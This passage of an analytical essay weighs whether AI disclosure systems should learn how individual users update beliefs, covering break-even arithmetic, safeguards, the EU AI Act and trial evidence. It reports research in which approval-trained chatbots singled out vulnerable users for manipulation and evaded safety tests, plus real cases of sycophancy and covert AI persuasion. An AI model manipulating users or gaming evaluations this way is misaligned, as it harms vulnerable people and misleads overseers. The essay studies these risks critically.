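- When users in a therapy-like conversation wanted encouragement to do something harmful, it encouraged them.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed with whatever opinion they seemed to hold, however extreme.

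The second of these is selective disclosure in its simplest form.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Their background information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other users' backgrounds implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged them to do harmful things and gave everyone else sensible advice. Although nobody designed a probe, training had much the same effect as probing every user and adapting to each type. The model tried slightly different responses on many users, and training reinforced the ones that received approval.

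Two countermeasures had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original.

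These users were language models, and the hints about who was susceptible were fairly obvious. Susceptibility is harder to detect in real users, though a chatbot that remembers months of conversations would have much more information about them. The trained model was also small, and Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective.

The milder problem has since occurred in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. This is consistent with Williams and colleagues' results about approval, but it isn't evidence that the model singled out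 susceptible users.

### Safeguards

The most obvious safeguard against covert probing is to tell users about it and get their consent. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit shows what can go wrong without this. For several months, researchers posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to change their minds, without telling its users. Some accounts claimed invented personal histories, including one that posed as a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a language model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish their results.

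The people on that forum had, in a sense, agreed to persuasion, but not to take part in an experiment or to let a machine profile them to find arguments that would work on them. The researchers argued that telling people would have made the study unfeasible. If so, the study relied on hiding this from them. A discloser can often avoid this problem by telling users in advance that some of its reports are tests, without saying which, much as patients in a drug trial know that they may get a placebo.

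Consent has limits, though. Users may agree without reading the notice, or may start to respond strategically once they know that the discloser is learning. Consent also doesn't stop the questions from affecting how users later update their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people think consent obtained through manipulation isn't valid, so a discloser that tells users only selected facts about the probing hasn't really got their consent.

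A discloser could instead learn only from disclosures it would have made anyway, so that no user gets worse information for the sake of an experiment. But the discloser may then learn very little. For example, a marketplace that always reports check B will never find out who would have done better with check A.

This safeguard also doesn't limit how the discloser uses what it learns. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned from ratings of ordinary conversations and still found the 2%.

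Probing with hypothetical or low-stakes questions protects users' real decisions. But if the marketplace asks what a merchant would do with an order that has a 75% chance of being fraudulent, it has already done the updating for her, so her answer reveals only her cutoff. To learn how she updates, it has to describe the evidence, for example that a certain check flags every fraudulent order and one in nine genuine ones. It also has to make clear that the order is imaginary, or she may form a false impression of her real customers. Even then, people may answer carelessly when their answers have no consequences, and the question may affect how they respond to the next real warning.

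Another approach is to penalise the system for changing users, but it is difficult to choose what to compare the change with. If any change in belief counts, the marketplace is penalised every time it correctly warns someone about fraud, and it can avoid the penalty by staying silent. Carroll and other colleagues proposed a better comparison in earlier work on recommender systems. They estimated how users' preferences would have shifted without the recommender and penalised departures from that. In their simulations, recommenders trained this way could avoid manipulative behaviour and still keep users engaged.

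But someone has to decide what "without the recommender" means. It could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's service or no service at all, and people's views might become more polarised under some of these than under others. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this choice involves value judgements that the mathematics can hide.

Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed, target the system's incentive to change the user's state rather than the change itself. The designer picks out the delicate parts of that state, which the system should have no reason to alter, and calculates the system's reward as if those parts had followed their natural course, whatever the system did. For a discloser, the belief about a particular order can't be delicate, because changing it is the purpose of the report, but alpha and the user's tastes could be.

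Under a path-specific objective, the persuading discloser that would otherwise try to raise alpha from 0.7 to 1 gets credit only for what a user with an alpha of 0.7 would have done. That user would ignore a report that raises the true probability to just 0.60, so the discloser no longer gains by building up trust and then weakening its evidence.

The method removes the incentive to change alpha, but alpha might still change by accident, and nothing in the objective would correct it. The method also needs a good causal model of the user. An adaptive discloser should respond to changes in alpha that would have happened anyway and ignore those it caused, but with a single user it can't observe what would have happened without its influence. Treating alpha as delicate would also remove any reward for teaching a user to weigh evidence better, which a serving discloser might reasonably want to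 do.

Finally, the discloser can let users see and correct what it has inferred about them. This makes the learning less covert and can provide information that the discloser couldn't get by observation alone. The sluggish merchant and the cautious one respond identically to every warning, so a marketplace that sees only their responses may assume that both underreact. If it shows them this conclusion, the cautious merchant, who knows her costs much better than the marketplace does, can explain that holding a genuine order costs her a lot.

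People are less likely to know their own alpha. A merchant who sees that the marketplace has labeled her slow to respond to evidence can't easily check the label, and seeing it might change how she reacts to the next warning. She might also change it strategically, to get stronger evidence from a discloser that wants to persuade her. Asking users what they want the system to do would probably be more useful. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month and use the answer in its recommendations. They note that a platform's interests can conflict with what its users say, so it may still have a reason to ignore the answer.

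A discloser that wants to serve users would probably do best to tell them it is learning how they update their beliefs, learn from ordinary disclosures first, and probe further only with users who have agreed to it. A discloser that wants to persuade has little reason to adopt any of these safeguards unless the law requires them.

### What the EU AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Article 5 also forbids systems that distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability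 or a person's social or economic situation.

While the Act was still being negotiated, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed definitions of intent and covertness. Its definition of intent would distinguish systems that manipulate people systematically from those that do so by chance. The final text covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a provider can't escape it just by showing that the distortion was a side effect of learning. However, the first prohibition still applies only if the system uses one of the listed kinds of technique.

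Most of these probes would probably be legal, because the harm from each is small. A merchant who loses a few orders while the marketplace tests her alpha would struggle to show significant harm, though one who went out of business might not. The second prohibition also covers only a few kinds of vulnerability. A system that finds users who overreact to weak evidence and sends them more of it exploits a weakness in how they update, but the prohibition applies only if that weakness is due to their age, a disability or their circumstances.

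## Deciding between the two, and combining them

A discloser that can learn how its users update beliefs still has to decide whether to do so. Five questions settle most cases, and it is best to ask them in this order because an early answer can make the rest unnecessary.

1. Does the best disclosure differ across the plausible set?
2. Could the user's responses reveal which disclosure is best for them?
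3. How many more decisions will this user face?
4. What does a failed probe cost?
5. Whose goals does the discloser serve?

The robust policy's regret is how much it loses in a round by not knowing the user's update rule, so learning the rule can't gain more than this per round on average. For check B, the regret is at most 0.01, so over ten claims even perfect knowledge of alpha would gain at most 0.10. If the discloser can reveal whether the claim is true, the regret in the running example is zero, so learning the rule gains nothing.

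A fixed policy can still choose different facts for different cases, which may provide much of the benefit people expect from personalisation. In the housing simulation from *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, choosing features separately for each home more than halved the loss, even though the algorithm learned nothing about the reader.

If the best disclosure depends on the user, learning can help only if some report makes users who need different disclosures respond differently. Check A does this for users with alphas of 0.8 and 0.55. The sluggish merchants respond to every warning just as the cautious ones do, so a marketplace would have to ask them about their costs or use a robust policy.

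Learning how a user updates beliefs makes early decisions worse and later ones better, so its value depends on how long the relationship lasts. If a patient makes only one decision, about surgery, the doctor has no later chance to use what they learned. Averages are also a poor guide when a failed test does permanent damage. A merchant can recover from a few bad orders, but a patient who turns down surgery because the doctor was testing weaker evidence may not get another chance. In that case the robust policy is better, however many decisions follow.

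### The break-even point for the two checks

Suppose the discloser starts by reporting A and switches permanently to B the first time the user ignores a positive result. The alternative is to report B throughout. Let *p* be the chance that the user's alpha is 0.8.

- If alpha is 0.8, the user acts on A and gains 0.05 a round instead of 0.04, so starting with A is worth an extra 0.01 a round.
- If alpha is 0.55, the user ignores A and misses the 0.04 a round that B would have given them. The first positive takes three rounds on average, so this costs about 0.12 in total.

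Starting with A therefore breaks even after about 12(1 − *p*)/*p* rounds.

Probing may also do harm that these payoffs leave out. For example, a merchant may trust the marketplace less once she learns that it had a better warning for her. If we count this harm as a loss of 0.02 in each of the three expected probing rounds, it adds 0.06 to the total loss from probing, whatever the user's alpha is.

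| Chance that alpha is 0.8 | Rounds to break even | Rounds with the charge for harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 78 |
| 0.1 | 108 | 168 |

The 0.02 figure is invented, but it is only half of what B is worth in a round, and it doubles the break-even point when *p* is 0.5.

The formula overstates the loss for very short relationships, which may end before the user has lost the full 0.12. Even over 100 rounds with *p* at 0.5, starting with A adds only 0.44 on average to the 4.00 that B would provide.

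Asking could involve a smaller loss. If a question reliably reveals alpha, and the user's time and annoyance amount to a loss of 0.02, the benefit makes up for that loss after 2/*p* rounds, or four rounds when *p* is 0.5. This assumes that the question doesn't change how the user weighs later evidence.

A persuading discloser, which only wants the user to act, gets an action in 33% of rounds from A if alpha is 0.8, and in 10% from B. When *p* is 0.2, it would gain by starting with A in any relationship of five rounds or more, while a discloser that serves the user would need at least 48. A persuading discloser therefore has reason to probe users even in relationships too short for the probing to benefit them.

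### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the user never makes a mistake. If users instead overlook one in ten of the positives that would normally move them, a user with an alpha of 0.8 will eventually overlook a positive A, and the discloser will switch to B for good. The switch happens after 30 rounds on average, so starting with A is worth only about 0.27 to this user in total, however long the relationship lasts. When *p* is 0.2, the policy never breaks even.

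The discloser could wait for two ignored positives in a row before switching. Users with an alpha of 0.55 would then lose twice as much from the test, but a user with an alpha of 0.8 would stay on A for about 330 rounds on average. If *p* is 0.2, the policy would break even after about 110 rounds.

It also assumes that alpha never changes. After switching to B, the discloser wouldn't notice if alpha rose to 0.8, so it would have to try A again occasionally. It can use the same formula to decide whether a retry is worthwhile, with *p* now being the chance that alpha has risen.

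The last assumption is that the two candidate rules are the right ones. Small errors in the alphas don't matter, because the choice of check depends only on whether alpha is above 0.7, but an error about the user's stakes can matter a lot. Suppose the user's cutoff is really 0.80 and they overreact, with an alpha of 1.2. A positive A raises their belief to 0.85 and they act, just as a user with an alpha of 0.8 and the usual cutoff would. But the true probability is only 0.75, so they lose 0.05 each time. The discloser sees a success and keeps reporting A, so the user loses about 0.017 a round, when B would gain them 0.02.

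Choosing the probes that a model rates as most informative can worsen the errors that arise when the model is wrong. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) simulates a learner that chooses observations this way. The learner improved faster than one that sampled at random when its model had the right form, but its predictions generalised worse than the random sampler's when it fitted a straight line to data from a curve. A discloser that isn't sure of its candidate rules should therefore include some reports that its model didn't choose.

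### Adaptive and fixed policies in practice

No published trial seems to have compared a policy that learns each user's updating rule with a fixed policy designed to be robust to it. The closest evidence comes from systems that adapt to something else about the user.

Tutoring provides the fairest comparison. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same lessons and the same AI tutor. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and an algorithm chose problems for the other half based on an estimate of what each student had mastered. Among the 770 students in the main analysis, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam. The difference was about 0.22 for beginners and almost zero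 for students who already knew some Python.

The result is encouraging but tentative. When the researchers included 154 final-year students, for whom the algorithm started late, the estimate fell to 0.11 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. The adaptive group also spent more time on the problems, which seems to account for most of the gain. A discloser who chooses better facts for a merchant may not get a similar benefit, because the merchant isn't trying to practise a skill.

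Chung and colleagues also list 31 earlier results on adaptive teaching. They classify 14 as finding a significant benefit, 12 as finding none and five as mixed or dependent on the type of student. A sensible fixed policy seems harder to beat than a random one. Twelve of the 31 included a random order among their comparisons, and eight of those found at least a partial benefit. The four that compared an adaptive order with one of rising or spiralling difficulty found no significant benefit, though they had only 69 to 212 participants each.

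In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) sent daily texts about walking to people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Daily steps rose by 19% in the group whose messages an adaptive algorithm chose, and by 1.6% in the group that got random messages from the same bank. But the random group got no feedback message 19.5% of the time, compared with 6% for the adaptive group, with a similar gap for motivational messages. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from sending more messages, which a fixed policy could also do.

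*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, which studied 1,121 adults over 60 days and found no statistically significant differences between groups. Depression scores fell by 3.1 points among people who received tips chosen by an algorithm, 2.5 points among those who received random tips, and 2.7 points among those who received only questions about their mood. The algorithm learned about each person only from that person's own mood ratings. It had seven options to compare (six kinds of tip, or none), so on average it tried each about eight times per person. The researchers suggest that it may have needed more data, or a model that pooled everyone's responses.

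Patient decision aids are closer to selective disclosure, because they give people facts about a medical choice. They usually tailor those facts to the patient's age or condition and don't learn how the patient responds. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of these aids, describes the effects of tailoring on health decisions as mixed. The systematic review *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids* found that tailoring was associated with worse decisions. It suggests that patients may distrust a personal risk estimate that conflicts with what they already know or leaves out a factor they think is important. But the review describes most of the tailoring as superficial, so its result may not apply to a system that adapts well.

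Evidence from lung cancer screening is more favourable. According to *Patient and Healthcare Provider Barriers in the LDCT Lung Cancer Screening Continuum*, people who used a tailored aid called Lung Talk learned more than those who read a standard information sheet. In another trial in the review, 63% of people who used a web tool answered correctly about the complications of follow-up tests, compared with 85% of those who used a paper grid. The review attributes this difference to format, which a fixed policy can also choose well or badly.

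Tailoring can also change how people interpret a fact. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, 141 cancer patients and survivors read about the side effects of chemotherapy in a hypothetical case. Some of the risks were for patients of their own age, sex and tumour stage, and others were for patients in general. When the risks were described only in words, such as "common", people gave higher and less accurate estimates for the tailored ones. Adding numbers removed the difference. An adaptive discloser that tells users it chose a fact for them might therefore change how much weight they give it, so it would be better to include the numbers.

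*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt and Chen, 2023) comes closest to addressing the choice between learning and committing. Its tool, Modiste, starts with no information about a person and learns which kind of help, such as an expert consensus or a language model's prediction, to give them on each type of question. Compared with policies that treat everyone alike, personalised policies did better only for people with certain patterns of expertise, which is a reason to start with the first of the five questions.

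### Combining the two

A discloser can combine learning with a fixed policy by pooling responses across a population and then fixing the policy for each person. In Li and Lin's model of a dating platform, each round brings a new user, but the platform can still learn because all users share the same prior. In the two-check example, the discloser would instead learn *p*, the share of users with an alpha of 0.8. Reporting A once to 300 merchants would produce about 100 positives, enough to estimate *p* to within about ten percentage points. The discloser could then report B to merchants who are likely to face few claims, and start with A for those who will pass the break-even point. Chung and colleagues similarly used data from a pilot study to form a first estimate of each new student's knowledge.

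This spreads the burden of learning over many people and works even when each relationship is short, but it can sacrifice a minority. If *p* is 0.9 and the discloser permanently reports A to everyone, one user in ten gains nothing. The sign of this failure is that the same few people repeatedly ignore positives while the average looks good.

A more cautious discloser can begin with the robust policy and use only the responses it already produces to narrow the set of plausible ways the user updates beliefs, though it may learn very slowly. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) describes this problem in a tutoring system that gave students material of much the same difficulty whatever their ability, so its records offered little support for learning a substantially different policy.

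Accidents can help the discloser learn alpha. Suppose check B is unavailable in 5% of rounds, so the discloser has to report A. A positive A then arrives about once in 60 rounds and tests alpha at no extra loss to the user. But a user with an alpha of 0.8 loses about 0.6 by waiting that long, while a user with an alpha of 0.55 loses only 0.12 from a deliberate test. If the relationship is long, waiting is better on average only if *p* is below about one in six or deliberate testing does other harm. If the plausible set is as wide after a year as it was at the start, waiting has failed, and the discloser should either test deliberately or stop claiming to learn.

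The discloser can also commit publicly to its adaptation rule. For instance, the marketplace could announce that it will report check A until a merchant ignores a positive result, and check B from then on. Merchants would then know what each report means, and outsiders could verify that the marketplace follows the rule.

An announced adaptation rule is a fixed policy for the whole relationship, so the discloser can judge it by the same criteria. Its largest regret is about 0.12 in total, however long the relationship lasts. The largest regret from always reporting B is 0.01 a round, which adds up to more than 0.12 after 12 rounds. The adaptive rule is therefore better under minimax regret in longer relationships. Always reporting B is better under the worst-case criterion however long the relationship lasts, because a user with an alpha of 0.55 never recovers what they lose during the test.

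Users can exploit a public rule, sometimes to their own detriment. A user with an alpha of 0.8 expects to gain 0.017 a round from A and 0.025 from B. If they expect more than about six further claims, ignoring one positive A to get B permanently will seem worthwhile to them, although they actually lose 0.01 a round by doing so. If many more merchants ignore their first positive after the announcement than before it, they are probably responding to the rule rather than the evidence.

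Finally, the discloser can let users choose between a fixed policy and an adaptive one. This respects the wishes of both people who don't want a system to study them and people who would accept some bad reports now for better ones later. But users may not know which would serve them better, as the previous example shows. There is little evidence on how well such choices work. *Prioritizing Equity in Design and Implementation of Consumer-Facing Digital Resources* discusses decision aids that let people choose how much detail they see. It concludes that the benefits are "not well understood", though related research suggests people engage more and remember more.

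Many users will probably keep whichever policy is the default. A discloser can test this by giving a random half of new users the fixed policy as their default and the other half the adaptive one. If nearly everyone keeps their default, the discloser has made the choice for them, and should set the default by the break-even calculation.
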